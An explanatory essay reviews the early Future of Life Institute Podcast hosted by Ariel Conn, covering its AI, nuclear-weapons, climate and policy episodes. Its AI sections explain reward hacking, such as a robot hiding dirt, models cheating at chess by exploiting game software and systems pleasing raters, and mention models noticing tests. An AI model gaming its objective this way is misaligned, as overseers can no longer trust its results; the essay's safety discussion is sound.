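# The Future of Life Institute Podcast under Ariel Conn, 2015–2019

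## What was the early FLI podcast, and how was it made?

The Future of Life Institute Podcast is an interview program about technologies that could do humanity great good or great harm. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit, has published it since December 2015. Ariel Conn, FLI's director of communications and outreach, hosted it for almost four years, turning a few one-off recordings into a monthly series before passing it to a colleague, Lucas Perry, in autumn 2019. Gus Docker now hosts and directs the program, according to FLI's *About* page.

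Five people founded FLI in March 2014: the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna and the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark. FLI's description of itself in the podcast directory Podm8 lists its concerns as artificial intelligence, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change. FLI calls the worst outcomes in each field existential risks, meaning human extinction or permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. In an interview with Daniel Filan about ten years later, Aguirre described the early FLI as mainly an academic group. It funded technical research on AI safety from 2015 and brought together academics, companies and a few policymakers who were not yet talking to each other. Human-level AI then seemed decades away, and the subject was, in Aguirre's words, "pleasantly abstract." Conn's podcast dates from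 this period, before FLI concentrated on AI and began to take up nuclear and biological dangers mostly where they involve AI.

In the Future of Life Institute (FLI) question-and-answer profile *Ariel Conn*, Conn described taking a degree in English, working in advertising and marketing for a few years, then going back to school for degrees in physics and geophysics. After a couple of years studying earthquakes, she moved into science communication and found FLI. She oversaw its media and outreach from 2015 to 2019, according to a later FLI biography, and for part of that time she also advised on weapons policy. So the podcast came out of a communications office, and its interviewer was a generalist whose employer had positions on many of the questions she asked. She said it was "impossible to keep up" with so many subjects.

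### From a 12-minute interview to a monthly series

Play Podcasts' *Future of Life Institute Podcast* lists the first recording in the feed as a 12-minute interview from December 22, 2015. In it, Seth Baum, who directed a small think tank, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, discussed whether the Paris climate agreement, then ten days old, could count as a success. An interview with David Wright about nuclear weapons followed in January 2016. Its title still looks like a file name, "nuclear_interview_David_Wright," and it has no description. The next episode appeared six months later.

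The show resumed on July 25, 2016 with "Earthquakes As Existential Risks?", in which Conn and Baum, with help from the seismologist Martin Chapman, tried to work out whether any earthquake could endanger all of humanity. FLI later noted in the listing that the episode was "just for fun" and compared it to the television show *MythBusters*. From then on Conn kept to a monthly schedule, with at least one episode for each of the 39 months from July 2016 to September 2019, although three came out one to three days late. Four months had two episodes, which brings the total to 45 with the first two interviews.

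The count takes care because the same feed also carried Perry's AI Alignment Podcast and Conn's separate climate series of autumn 2019, *Not Cool*. Most of Perry's episodes have the prefix "AIAP," but his discussions of metaethics from August 2018 and distributed computing from February 7, 2019 do not. FLI's page for the February episode, *The Byzantine Generals' Problem, Poisoning, and Distributed Machine Learning* (Future of Life Institute, 2019), has the AI Alignment Podcast label. *Feeding Everyone in a Global Catastrophe with Dave Denkenberger & Joshua Pearce* (Future of Life Institute, 2019) confirms that the last of the 45, from September 30, 2019, was Conn's. Twelve listings from before 2018 don't name the interviewer, and some use only "I" or "we." The evidence for crediting those to Conn is the *FLI October, 2019 Newsletter*, in which Revathi Kumar (2019) thanked her for hosting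 the series "for the last several years." That is good evidence for the series as a whole but weaker evidence for any single early recording.

### The usual format

In 29 of the 45 episodes, Conn talked with two guests who knew different sides of the same subject or had written something together. Eight episodes had a single guest, often someone with a new book or report, such as the cosmologist Martin Rees in October 2018. In the two-part episode of February 2019, Tegmark joined Conn to interview the biologist Matthew Meselson. The remaining six episodes had larger groups of speakers.

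Conn did some interviews in person. She met the climate scientists Kevin Trenberth and Brian Toon in Boulder, Colorado, and recorded an episode on autonomous weapons at a United Nations meeting where diplomats were discussing a ban. For half of the June 2017 episode, she spent two months collecting short statements supporting a nuclear weapons ban, including one from Congresswoman Barbara Lee.

The running times listed in Play Podcasts rose quickly at first and then leveled off. The 2018 average is high because of two episodes of about two hours each. Without them it would be 50 minutes, close to the 2019 average.

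| Period | Episodes | Average length | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 to December 2016 | 9 | 29 minutes | 46 minutes |
| 2017 | 12 | 46 minutes | 58 minutes |
| 2018 | 13 | 61 minutes | 126 minutes |
| January to August 2019 | 10 | 49 minutes | 69 minutes |

Every January Conn and two researchers reviewed the past year's progress in AI, and every December she made a year-end episode, at first with FLI's own team. FLI also published transcripts on its website, including an early one for *FLI 2016* (2016), the first of the year-end programs. The transcripts are readable but contain some errors. In one, *The Age of Em*, a book that the economist Robin Hanson had discussed on the show two years earlier, appears as "Age of M."

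### Who came on

By main subject, 16 episodes were about AI, 12 about weapons, five about climate change and three about biology. The other nine covered forecasting, careers, disaster survival and the future in general. The categories overlap; one weapons episode, for example, covered how AI might affect nuclear deterrence. Most of the weapons episodes were about nuclear weapons, with topics including nuclear winter (the global cooling that soot from burning cities would cause) and the United Nations treaty banning nuclear weapons, adopted in July 2017. The others were about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack.

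University researchers were the largest group of guests. Campaigners appeared mainly in the weapons episodes: Beatrice Fihn of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, Susi Snyder and Miriam Struyk of the Dutch peace organization PAX, and Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British group that works on arms and civilian harm. Policy analysts grew more common in the later years. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, appeared twice in 2018, and Helen Toner and Elsa Kania of Georgetown University discussed Chinese AI in August 2019. People from AI companies were rarer, though Dario Amodei and Ian Goodfellow appeared while working at OpenAI.

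Baum was the most frequent outside guest, with four appearances. Toon, Moyes, Scharre and the ethicist Peter Asaro each appeared twice. Tegmark, FLI's president, took part in at least six episodes, more than any outside guest. A founder, employee or board member of FLI other than Conn spoke in at least 15 of the 45 episodes, or a third. Some were there as experts in their own right, as when Krakovna discussed AI accidents, but that is a high share for a show that presented itself as interviews with experts. Listeners were hearing FLI's outlook from guests as well as from the host.

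### A worked example: December 2018

Conn opened the longest episode, the Future of Life Institute's *Existential Hope in 2019 and Beyond* (2018), by telling listeners that she was leaving "our standard two-guest interview format" because the topic needed more voices. She had interviewed six people over a few days: Aguirre and Tegmark; Gaia Dempsey, a technology entrepreneur; Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies; Josh Clark, who had just made a podcast series about existential risks; and Anders Sandberg of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

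An episode on autonomous weapons the previous July also had six guests, but Conn ran those interviews one after another and listed the starting times so listeners could skip around. In December she cut up the interviews and arranged the pieces by theme. Aguirre and Tegmark begin with what technology can and cannot fix, Dempsey and Duettmann discuss the same question, and Conn links the parts with short narration. Well into the program, she remarks that nobody has heard from Sandberg yet and brings him in on Clark's point about the distant future. The episode sounds like a round table, but the guests do not respond to one another, so nobody has to defend a view when they disagree.

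They do differ over the title phrase. Duettmann credited "existential hope" to the philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, who used it for the chance of something extremely good happening, the mirror image of an existential risk. Sandberg's version was close to that: the future may turn out grander than anyone expects. For Tegmark the phrase meant picturing an inspiring future and then working for it, and for Dempsey it meant the lasting human capacity to find meaning in life. So two of them were talking about what might happen to humanity and two about an attitude to it. Conn ended by asking everyone for a definition and left the answers side by side. (Clark's is missing.)

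Sandberg made the most developed argument, which concerned why nobody has found aliens. The usual estimate of how many civilizations exist multiplies factors such as the number of stars, the chance that life begins on a planet, the chance that it becomes intelligent and the time that intelligence survives. People tend to use a single reasonable-looking guess for each factor and conclude that the universe is crowded. Sandberg and his colleagues instead gave each factor its full range of credible values and multiplied the ranges. The chance of life beginning might be far smaller than one in a million, which would be consistent with physics. Even someone who is optimistic about the average number of civilizations then has to accept a substantial probability that humanity is alone in the Milky Way, or in the whole observable universe.

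This bears on hope because of Hanson's Great Filter, the idea that at least one step between dead matter and a lasting civilization must be very unlikely. Humanity has already passed that step if it is the origin of life or of intelligence, but still faces it if it is the survival of intelligent species. Sandberg argued that an empty sky lowers estimates of how often life and intelligence arise much more than estimates of how long civilizations last, which is mildly good news. He called the evidence from missing civilizations "very weak" and said a single observation could overturn any amount of such mathematics.

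Other claims got an easier ride than they deserved. Tegmark said that shared positive visions produce cooperation, and gave as one example Silicon Valley, which he traced to President Kennedy's call to go to space. The valley's first semiconductor firms date from the 1950s, before Kennedy took office, and Conn did not take him up on it. When she asked Duettmann about unequal access to technology, the reply was about a world of voluntary cooperation, and the question of access dropped out of the conversation. She did better with practical questions. She told Dempsey that she doubted technology alone could solve today's problems, and she asked Sandberg why software fails so much more often than airplanes do. (Mostly because buyers will not pay for better, he said, and partly because billions of moving parts are hard to get right.)

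Part of the program was an annual report, in which Tegmark listed four achievements of 2018: a pledge by companies and researchers not to build lethal autonomous weapons; $2 million in grants to ten research groups, with money from Elon Musk; California's endorsement of the Asilomar Principles, 23 guidelines for AI that came out of an FLI conference; and a $50,000 award to the family of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. Conn also discussed a summit planned for March 2019, and told listeners that she and Dempsey were working on it together. People from government, universities and industry would imagine in detail a world about 20 years ahead. Dempsey explained the method, called worldbuilding, by supposing that all schooling had moved into virtual reality and asking what else would have to change, from server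 farms to the law.

### Perry's series and the handover

By then FLI had two interview shows. Perry had started the AI Alignment Podcast in April 2018. The Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018) is dated April 4, although the episode reached the feed three weeks later. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Conn's February 2018 episode was about alignment, with Perry as one of its two guests, but Perry's series covered the subject in much more depth. His first guest explained how a machine might work out what people want by watching what they do. Later guests argued about whether moral facts exist and whether science can explain consciousness.

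From April 25, 2018 to the end of September 2019, the two series shared the feed, with 17 episodes by Perry and 21 by Conn, which alternate in the listings on Podm8. Conn kept AI policy, public opinion, the January reviews and everything that was not about AI. The hosts' guests and subjects sometimes overlapped. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, talked to Perry in July 2018 and to Conn in January 2019, and in August 2019 each host made an episode about AI in China, two weeks apart.

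Conn's last monthly episode, on how to feed the world after a global catastrophe, came out on September 30, 2019. On October 31, Perry hosted the next one, a conversation with Aguirre about physics and Zen koans. Kumar announced the change on November 1 and wrote that Conn was "transitioning out of her role." Conn was still releasing *Not Cool*, whose twenty-fourth episode appeared on November 19, according to Podm8.

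## What did the AI episodes say, and how do they read now?

Conn's first AI episode, in August 2016, grew out of her puzzlement at that summer's four White House symposia on AI, all of which she had watched. Researchers there kept insisting that talks stick to short-term issues, yet they described work on control, transparency and bias that would matter for advanced systems too. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, had compared worrying about distant AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Conn (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, answered that overpopulation is already a problem on Earth, and that solving it now would save anyone from facing it again later. Baum then interviewed Amodei, a researcher who had recently moved from Google to OpenAI.

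### Cleaning robots and cheating machines

Amodei was the lead author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," a paper from that summer on how machine learning systems go wrong. These systems learn by improving their score on an objective function, a formula that measures how well they are doing, such as the share of words a speech recognizer gets right. The formula may leave out something that matters, it may be correct but require a person's judgment every time, or the system may do harm before it has finished learning. The paper's running example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its formula covers only moving a box, pushes a wet mop into an electrical outlet while experimenting, and uses factory chemicals in an office.

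Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the job. If a cleaning robot is rewarded for seeing as little dirt as possible, it can clean the room, but it can also close its eyes or shovel the mess into a closet. Amodei said one common cause is that the system sees only part of its surroundings, so the formula may reward it for hiding things.

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system when nobody has time to check everything. The robot has to throw out trash without throwing out anyone's belongings. If it asks about every object, it will always be right, but nobody will buy it. So it has to ask about a few objects and predict the answers for the rest. Baum thought this sounded easy enough to train. Amodei agreed about the robot, but he meant it to illustrate that human preferences are full of fine distinctions, such as whether a concert ticket is for yesterday,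 and therefore trash, or for tomorrow.

On Conn's opening question, Amodei took a middle position. He thought the scenarios of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, were mostly these same problems in a system more powerful than people. He disagreed with the AI safety community about tactics, and wanted to work on failures that researchers could test now, then correct their ideas and test again. A year later, the blogger jefftk's *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017) reported the same view, that the most valuable safety research also helps with today's problems. This approach was also good diplomacy. Amodei said that even Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term worries, had praised the paper. In the notes to its *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), the careers organization 80,000 Hours recommended Conn's episode as a detailed interview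 about the paper.

Of the topics in the interview, reward hacking remains the most relevant. On a later FLI episode, republished as The Cognitive Revolution's *Reward Hacking by Reasoning Models & Loss of Control Scenarios*, Jeffrey Ladish discussed a study by his organization, Palisade Research, in which AI models cheated at chess by exploiting the software around the game. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, Irving, chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, discussed reward hacking, models that notice when someone is testing them, and why current safety techniques may be hard to make highly reliable. In 2016, Amodei hoped that early results would attract more researchers until the field reached a healthy size, though he said this might be too optimistic. More researchers have since joined the field,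 but reward hacking remains a problem.

*Navigating AI Safety*, a March 2018 episode, was devoted to deliberate misuse of AI. Krakovna and Shahar Avin of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk discussed a new report on the subject. One of its warnings was that AI would make it easy to write a convincing fraudulent message for each victim. Conn asked whether such misuse was inevitable and how to keep useful technology from people who would do harm with it.

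That worry is now a government concern. Irving described models that outperform experts on critical security tasks. In June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order on AI innovation and security. *The AI Policy Podcast*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, said Anthropic's Mythos model inspired the order. The earlier episode's division between malice and accident has held up less well. The Future of Life Institute's *Why AI Hacking Is Becoming Hard to Control* covers reward hacking and cyberattacks together, with good reason, because an agent trying to maximize its score may break into a computer that nobody told it to attack.

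### Three January reviews

The annual reviews are the easiest episodes to check against events. Richard Mallah, FLI's director of AI projects, was a guest on the first two, with a different researcher each time. The guests on the third were two researchers from outside FLI.

| Review | Guests | Some advances they discussed | Some worries |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Ian Goodfellow, Richard Mallah | AlphaGo, Google's neural translation, pictures made from text | Lost jobs, concentrated wealth, fake media |
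| January 2018 | Chelsea Finn, Richard Mallah | AlphaZero, translation without matched texts, systems that learn how to learn | Fake video, unfair decisions |
| January 2019 | David Krueger, Roman Yampolskiy | AlphaStar, AlphaFold, robot dexterity | Fake video |

*AI Breakthroughs with Ian Goodfellow and Richard Mallah* (Conn, 2017) gives a clear account of why AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, mattered. A Go player can choose among hundreds of moves each turn, against about thirty in chess, so no computer can work through all the possible games. AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, and it looked ahead along only a few thousand paths. It also improved by playing against itself. Goodfellow pointed out that a checkers program had done this in 1959. He said that most of the core methods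 were decades old, and that what had changed was the data, the computing power and the care that went into using them.

Goodfellow's most precise forecast was about speech. WaveNet, another DeepMind system, produced realistic voices but took about two minutes to make one second of sound. He expected someone to make such systems fast enough for conversation within a year or two. Google put a version that was a thousand times faster into its voice assistant that October.

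He was also right about general agents, but not about how developers would build them. OpenAI had just released Universe, software that let one AI agent play many computer games with keystrokes and mouse movements, as a person would. Goodfellow hoped agents trained on a few racing games would learn to play any racing game, and that some would learn to use a web browser. He was encouraged by Google's translation system, which had got better at each language by learning many at once. By late 2026, agents that browse the web, write software and work for hours on their own are ordinary products. Developers built them mainly by training large language models on text and then teaching them to use tools, and training on racing games contributed little.

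Goodfellow's hopes about data came partly true. At Google he had trained a system to read house numbers using more than 10 million labeled pictures, whereas a child learns numbers from a few examples. Once machines could learn that way, he said, AI would become "more democratic," because companies would no longer need gigantic data sets. Today's models can learn new tasks from a handful of examples, but they got that ability by training on enormous amounts of data, at a cost few companies can afford. Goodfellow had said that advanced AI took a lot of computers as well as a lot of data. Conn liked the idea of more democratic AI but didn't ask what would happen to the need for computers.

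A year later, Finn, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, named two obstacles in the Future of Life Institute's *Top AI Breakthroughs and Challenges of 2017* (2018). The first came up when Conn asked how a program like AlphaZero, which had taught itself chess, shogi and Go without studying any human games, could work outside a world of strict rules. Finn replied that a computer can simulate a board game perfectly, giving the program many lifetimes of practice. Nobody knew how to simulate the physical world that well, and a robot that fails can break things. She said robotics had a long way to go. The institute's list of topics for the January 2019 episode includes two ways around this. OpenAI trained Dactyl, a robot hand, in varied simulations so that it could cope with a real world that matched none of them. Google's QT-Opt learned to grasp objects from hundreds of thousands of real attempts.

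Finn's other obstacle was that generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow invented, had done much less for language than for pictures. In this method, one network makes fakes and a second tries to spot them, so each forces the other to improve. She was right about the method, but language was about to advance faster than every other area of AI through a different one. In June 2017, Google's "Attention Is All You Need" had introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Neither guest mentioned it when discussing the year's breakthroughs. It is on the reading list for the 2019 episode, along with an OpenAI analysis of how fast the computing power used in AI was growing. The third review, with a safety researcher and a doctoral student as guests, therefore came closest to what happened next.

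The 2018 review picked out one piece of safety research that proved important. Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had found a way to train a system by showing people pairs of short clips of its behavior and asking which was better. Mallah compared this to an optometrist asking which lens is better. It was a partial answer to the scalable oversight problem, since people judged a small sample and the system learned to predict their other choices. Finn said the method was appealing because real-world tasks, such as a robot setting a table, don't come with a score as games do. Companies later used it to turn language models into chat assistants. Finn thought that a system that successfully optimized for people's preferences would basically be guaranteed to behave in ways they liked. But a system can also learn to do what merely looks good to the person choosing, which is another form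 of reward hacking.

All three reviews covered fake media. Mallah mentioned Adobe's demonstration of software that could make a recorded voice say anything typed into it. Finn suggested that social media sites detect and label fakes, but admitted this would solve only part of the problem. Conn said the possibility that one fake video could set off a chain of other crises was some of the scariest material she had seen. That fear was better founded than much of the show's talk about the distant future.

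### Forecasts, the public and governments

Few guests made forecasts as easy to score as Goodfellow's on speech. In July 2017, Aguirre and Andrew Critch discussed how to make better ones in "The Art of Predicting." Aguirre had cofounded Metaculus, a website that combines many people's estimates of what will happen in science and technology, and Critch was an AI safety researcher who had worked as an algorithmic stock trader. According to the episode description on Play Podcasts, they covered what makes a prediction good, how predicting an eclipse differs from predicting the weather, and how to forecast AI better. An eclipse depends on a few regular motions, but small errors in a weather forecast grow until the forecast is useless, and AI looks more like the weather. The description gives no date or probability for any AI milestone, so it is evidence that the podcast was interested in forecasting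 methods rather than that its guests had foresight.

Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence* reported a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults on topics from automation to international cooperation. Baobao Zhang, then a doctoral student at Yale, gave Conn the main results in the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Of those surveyed, 82% thought AI needed careful management, 41% supported developing it and 22% opposed it. The median respondent saw a 54% chance that within ten years machines would do almost all economically important tasks better than a typical person.

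AI researchers expected it to take much longer. Zhang and Dafoe had worked with Katja Grace on an earlier survey of them, which Filan (2021) discussed with her in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*. Those researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at every task within 45 years. Conn asked whether the two groups had different things in mind. Zhang said that was part of the reason, since the researchers' definition set a higher bar, but a pilot survey using the same definition had found the same gap. She suggested that the public might not understand what AI research involves. The public's ten-year forecast runs to June 2028. AI does not yet meet Zhang's definition, but the public's estimate of 54% no longer looks like a mistake that needs explaining, even if many respondents reached it for poor reasons.

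Americans have become warier since. In a Pew Research Center survey in June 2025, half of adults said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and 10% said the reverse. Pew asked about feelings and Zhang asked about support for development, so the figures don't measure a trend exactly. Trust was already low in 2018, when only 50% of respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers, who were among the most trusted developers of AI. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours that the public and AI experts both dislike the options for who would govern AI. The Maxwell School's *Zhang Quoted in Christian Science Monitor Article on Americans’ Skepticism of AI* (2026) describes Americans as more skeptical of AI than people in most other countries, with little trust in government oversight.

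Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had argued that this kind of distrust would hold AI back. He and Jessica Cussins, an FLI policy specialist, were guests on the August 2018 episode, *Artificial Intelligence*. Dafoe compared AI to electricity and the printing press, but thought it might change more than either because it does the thinking that people now get paid for. His advice on regulation began with externalities, the effects of a transaction on people who took no part in it. He said that when those effects stay local, towns should try different rules and learn from one another. When the effects cross borders, countries have to negotiate, with higher stakes and no chance to experiment first. He thought most of AI's effects were international.

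Dafoe also warned that regulation might be out of date by the time it took effect. Cussins disputed the idea that technology simply moves faster than government, arguing that people and institutions choose what to build, so ethics and policy can shape technology at the design stage. She contrasted France, which wanted the state to lead, with the United States, where the Trump administration was removing barriers for companies and most new federal activity concerned defense. Congress was still discussing basic rules in 2026, when two representatives released a draft federal framework for AI.

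In August 2019, Helen Toner and Elsa Kania challenged the habit of describing American and Chinese AI as an arms race. Zhang's survey had already shown that the public's views on this were muddled. Respondents wanted the United States to invest more in military AI to keep up with China, but also to work with China to avoid a race. Warning them about the dangers of a race reduced their support for the investment. When Conn asked whether people misunderstood the trade-off or were just hopeful, Zhang said she didn't know yet.

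Toner and Kania were right that "arms race" leaves out too much, though there is more of a race now than there was in 2019. The United States and China compete hard over AI hardware, but they also trade in it and share some of the same fears. One CSIS episode covered both Nvidia getting permission to sell advanced H200 chips to China and the indictment of a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro on charges of smuggling Nvidia chips there. In Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse of the consultancy Concordia AI described a Chinese government and research community that knew the risks and were working on them.

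### The critics' episode

The sharpest criticism of FLI's priorities came in *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe* (Future of Life Institute, November 2017). Maynard, a physicist, directed a laboratory on risk at Arizona State University, and Stilgoe studied science policy at University College London. Regulators usually define risk as the harm something can do combined with the likelihood of that harm. Maynard preferred to define it as a threat to anything people value, including a job or a sense of identity. Stilgoe added that technology can do damage even when it works perfectly, because the benefits tend to go to people who are already powerful.

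Stilgoe and Maynard both thought companies define risk to suit themselves. Their main example was the self-driving car. Engineers and philosophers liked to debate the trolley problem, in which a car must choose whom to hit. The show's previous episode had been about it. Stilgoe called the problem "extremely convenient" for them because it turned a political question into a calculation. He cared more about who would own the cars, what kind of cities they would produce and whether they would help people who can't drive. He wanted governments and the public to share those decisions. Maynard, who was eager for the cars to arrive, thought companies would also do better business if they consulted people early.

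Conn then asked how to handle superintelligence when many researchers doubted that anyone would ever build it. Maynard said that spending millions on a hypothetical threat rather than on biased algorithms and automated decisions made no sense to him. Stilgoe agreed that the balance had shifted much too far toward speculative risks. He said this happened because scientists who meet to discuss risks tend to frame them as scientific problems, so they usually propose that engineers address dangerous AI with more AI.

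This was a direct challenge to FLI, which announced another round of grants for AI safety research a few weeks later. Conn didn't take it up, though she could have asked how much money was actually going to each kind of problem, or raised Amodei's point from an earlier episode that the same research can serve both. She responded instead to a remark about researchers who hide risks for fear of a public backlash, saying she doubted a backlash would stop their work. Maynard replied that most people don't object to new technology but get angry when they find out that someone has concealed a danger.

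When Elon Musk came up, Conn disclosed that he supported FLI and defended him, saying his remarks usually seemed more reasonable in context than in the headlines. When she asked about the media's role, Stilgoe said that blaming the media was too easy and that the real problem was a culture ready to believe in simple technological solutions. Conn deserves credit for the disclosure, but by defending Musk she took a side in the argument.

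The guests' concern about who controls technology looks stronger now, partly because of what other people on the show went on to do. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, as Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* notes, so he runs one of the companies whose choices Stilgoe wanted the public to have a say in. Toner joined OpenAI's board in 2021 and was one of the directors who dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman returned within days. Goodfellow was directing machine learning at Apple by 2019, when he appeared on Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ian Goodfellow*. Zhang is now an associate professor at Syracuse University, where she specializes in the politics of AI. Krakovna works on safety at Google DeepMind, though she had joined DeepMind before her 2018 episode. There is no sign that the podcast helped any of them, but Conn was good at finding people who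 were already doing notable work.

Conn was less good at finding people who would argue with each other. Stilgoe was sorry to have agreed with Maynard so much, and nobody was there to make FLI's case against them. Ng's joke about Mars opened the first AI episode, but he wasn't there to defend it. Listeners heard serious objections to FLI's outlook, and Conn asked fair questions about them, but guests rarely had to answer the objections.

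## What did the episodes on weapons, biology and climate say?

Conn's guests on nuclear weapons agreed with each other at least as much as her AI guests did, but they gave listeners more numbers to check. In *Nuclear Winter with Alan Robock and Brian Toon* (2016), she talked to Robock, a meteorologist at Rutgers University, and Toon, a physicist at the University of Colorado who had helped write the first major paper on nuclear winter in 1983. They described a war in which India and Pakistan each drop 50 bombs the size of the one that destroyed Hiroshima, using less than 1% of the world's nuclear arsenal in total.

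### Smoke, cold and hunger

The bombs would set cities on fire. Toon's group took the area that burned in Hiroshima, applied it to modern cities and estimated 6.5 million tons of smoke. Robock put 5 million tons into a NASA climate model. Black smoke absorbs sunlight, so it heats up and rises into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out and winds carry it around the world. The volcano Pinatubo put two to four times as much material into the stratosphere in 1991, Toon said, but that was sulfuric acid, which is transparent. Volcanic material also falls out sooner, with about a third remaining after one year, whereas a third of the smoke would remain after seven.

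In the model, the world's average temperature fell by about 1.5°C, and by more in the middle of continents, for a decade or longer. Summers stayed above freezing, so Robock didn't count this as a true nuclear winter, but he said it would be colder than the Little Ice Age. He and his colleagues then used crop models to estimate how less warmth, light and rain would affect wheat, corn, soybeans and rice. Food production fell by 20 to 40% for five years and by 10 to 20% for the next five.

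A war between the United States and Russia would produce about 150 million tons of smoke and keep the main grain regions below freezing for a couple of years. Cuts in the two arsenals since the 1980s have made little difference to these effects, because both countries had many more bombs than targets and can still burn the same cities. Robock concluded that a country launching a successful first strike would starve even if nobody fired back. He did not expect human extinction. People in New Zealand would probably survive on fish and sheep, but without modern medicine and most other modern goods.

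Conn asked about critics who doubted that the smoke would rise so high or spread so far. Toon replied that "the only people that have been critical are Alan and I." This was wrong even by his own account, since he had just dismissed a 1980s article by Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, who expected something more like autumn than winter. He and Robock acknowledged that they didn't know how much there is to burn in a modern city, how fires would spread through it, whether smoke particles would clump together or change chemically, or how many weapons anyone would use. In the transcript, Conn twice gives the amount of smoke as 5 billion tons, a thousand times too much, and neither guest corrects her.

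Two years later, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires in detail, using a suburb of Atlanta as their model city. Most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, and the effect on the climate was small. Robock, Toon and others replied that the suburb had much less to burn than a dense Asian city and that the simulation covered too little time. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory then varied the amount of fuel and found that the smoke stayed low when there was little to burn but climbed and cooled the world when there was a lot. The dispute therefore depends largely on the first item on Toon's list of unknowns.

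Robock had also wanted a proper study of famine. The only estimate he could give Conn for the smaller war, one to two billion deaths, came from a paper he said "waved its hands." In 2022, he, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that about 255 million people would be without food by the end of the second year with 5 million tons of soot, and more than 5 billion with 150 million tons. The newest broad assessment, from the US National Academies in 2025, covered the steps from the choice of targets to the harvest. The committee found large uncertainties at every step and called for more research. Toon had complained to Conn that the Academies hadn't studied the question since the 1980s.

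### Computers in the nuclear chain of command

Robock also feared an accidental war, a subject Conn returned to in *AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2018). Her guests were Paul Scharre, who had worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, and Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania. They began with the false alarm of 1983, when a warning system reported five American missiles to Stanislav Petrov. Petrov knew that the system was new and probably had faults, and that a real first strike would involve far more missiles. Scharre said that a computer in Petrov's place would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do.

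Both guests were more worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer over one's own judgment, than about a government handing a machine the decision to launch, which neither expected. A future officer in Petrov's position might have a much better warning system, with a long record of being right, and go along with it on the day it was wrong. Officials might not see this danger coming because they could truthfully say that a human was in charge.

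Horowitz said the countries most tempted to automate would be those that fear losing their weapons in a first strike. They have reason to act quickly, or to arrange a response that works even if their leaders are dead, while a country sure it can retaliate has time to think. The Soviet Union reportedly built such a system, Perimeter, which could pass launch authority to an officer in a bunker if Moscow stopped communicating. Americans were horrified by it, but Scharre thought it made sense from the Soviet side, because leaders who knew that retaliation was assured would feel less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning.

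Horowitz's greatest fear was that AI could make conventional war much faster. A country with a vulnerable nuclear arsenal might then expect to lose quickly and prepare to use its nuclear weapons earlier. He and his fellow guest Scharre had one of the show's few real disagreements. Scharre wanted an international norm against putting nuclear weapons on drones. Horowitz agreed that nuclear drones were a bad idea, but doubted that a norm would stop the countries most likely to want them, whose missiles in fixed silos might be easier to destroy.

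The episode's concerns are still current. In TNSR's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), Horowitz still discussed automation bias and the danger of "machine-speed" conflict for states that doubt their ability to retaliate. He added the problem that AI for nuclear uses has to rely on simulated data. Scharre has since talked to 80,000 Hours about a "flash war," in which machines escalate faster than people can control. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement addresses the danger Conn's guests thought least likely, but not the ones they thought most serious. FLI has kept working on the subject. In February 2026 it held a roundtable with the Federation of American Scientists, which the federation summarized in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

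### Would anyone test again?

Several other episodes dealt with nuclear weapons. One covered the odds of nuclear war, and *Nuclear Dilemmas, From North Korea to Iran* covered how researchers monitor weapons tests with public data. Before *Is Nuclear Weapons Testing Back on the Horizon?* (2019), the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency had just said that Russia was probably carrying out forbidden low-yield tests, and had raised similar suspicions about China. Conn asked two arms control experts, Jeffrey Lewis and Alex Bell, whether to believe these claims.

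The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions of any size. By then 168 countries had ratified it, but it can't take effect until certain others, including the United States, do too. Its monitoring network was already running, with 321 stations that pick up shaking in the ground, sound in the oceans and air, and radioactive particles. Lewis said it could detect explosions equal to about 1,000 tons of conventional explosive, and often smaller ones. But the alleged experiments might release no more energy than a few pounds of explosive, or perhaps 100 kilograms. When Conn, who had studied earthquakes, asked whether seismologists could detect something so small, Lewis said they would need a station right next to it.

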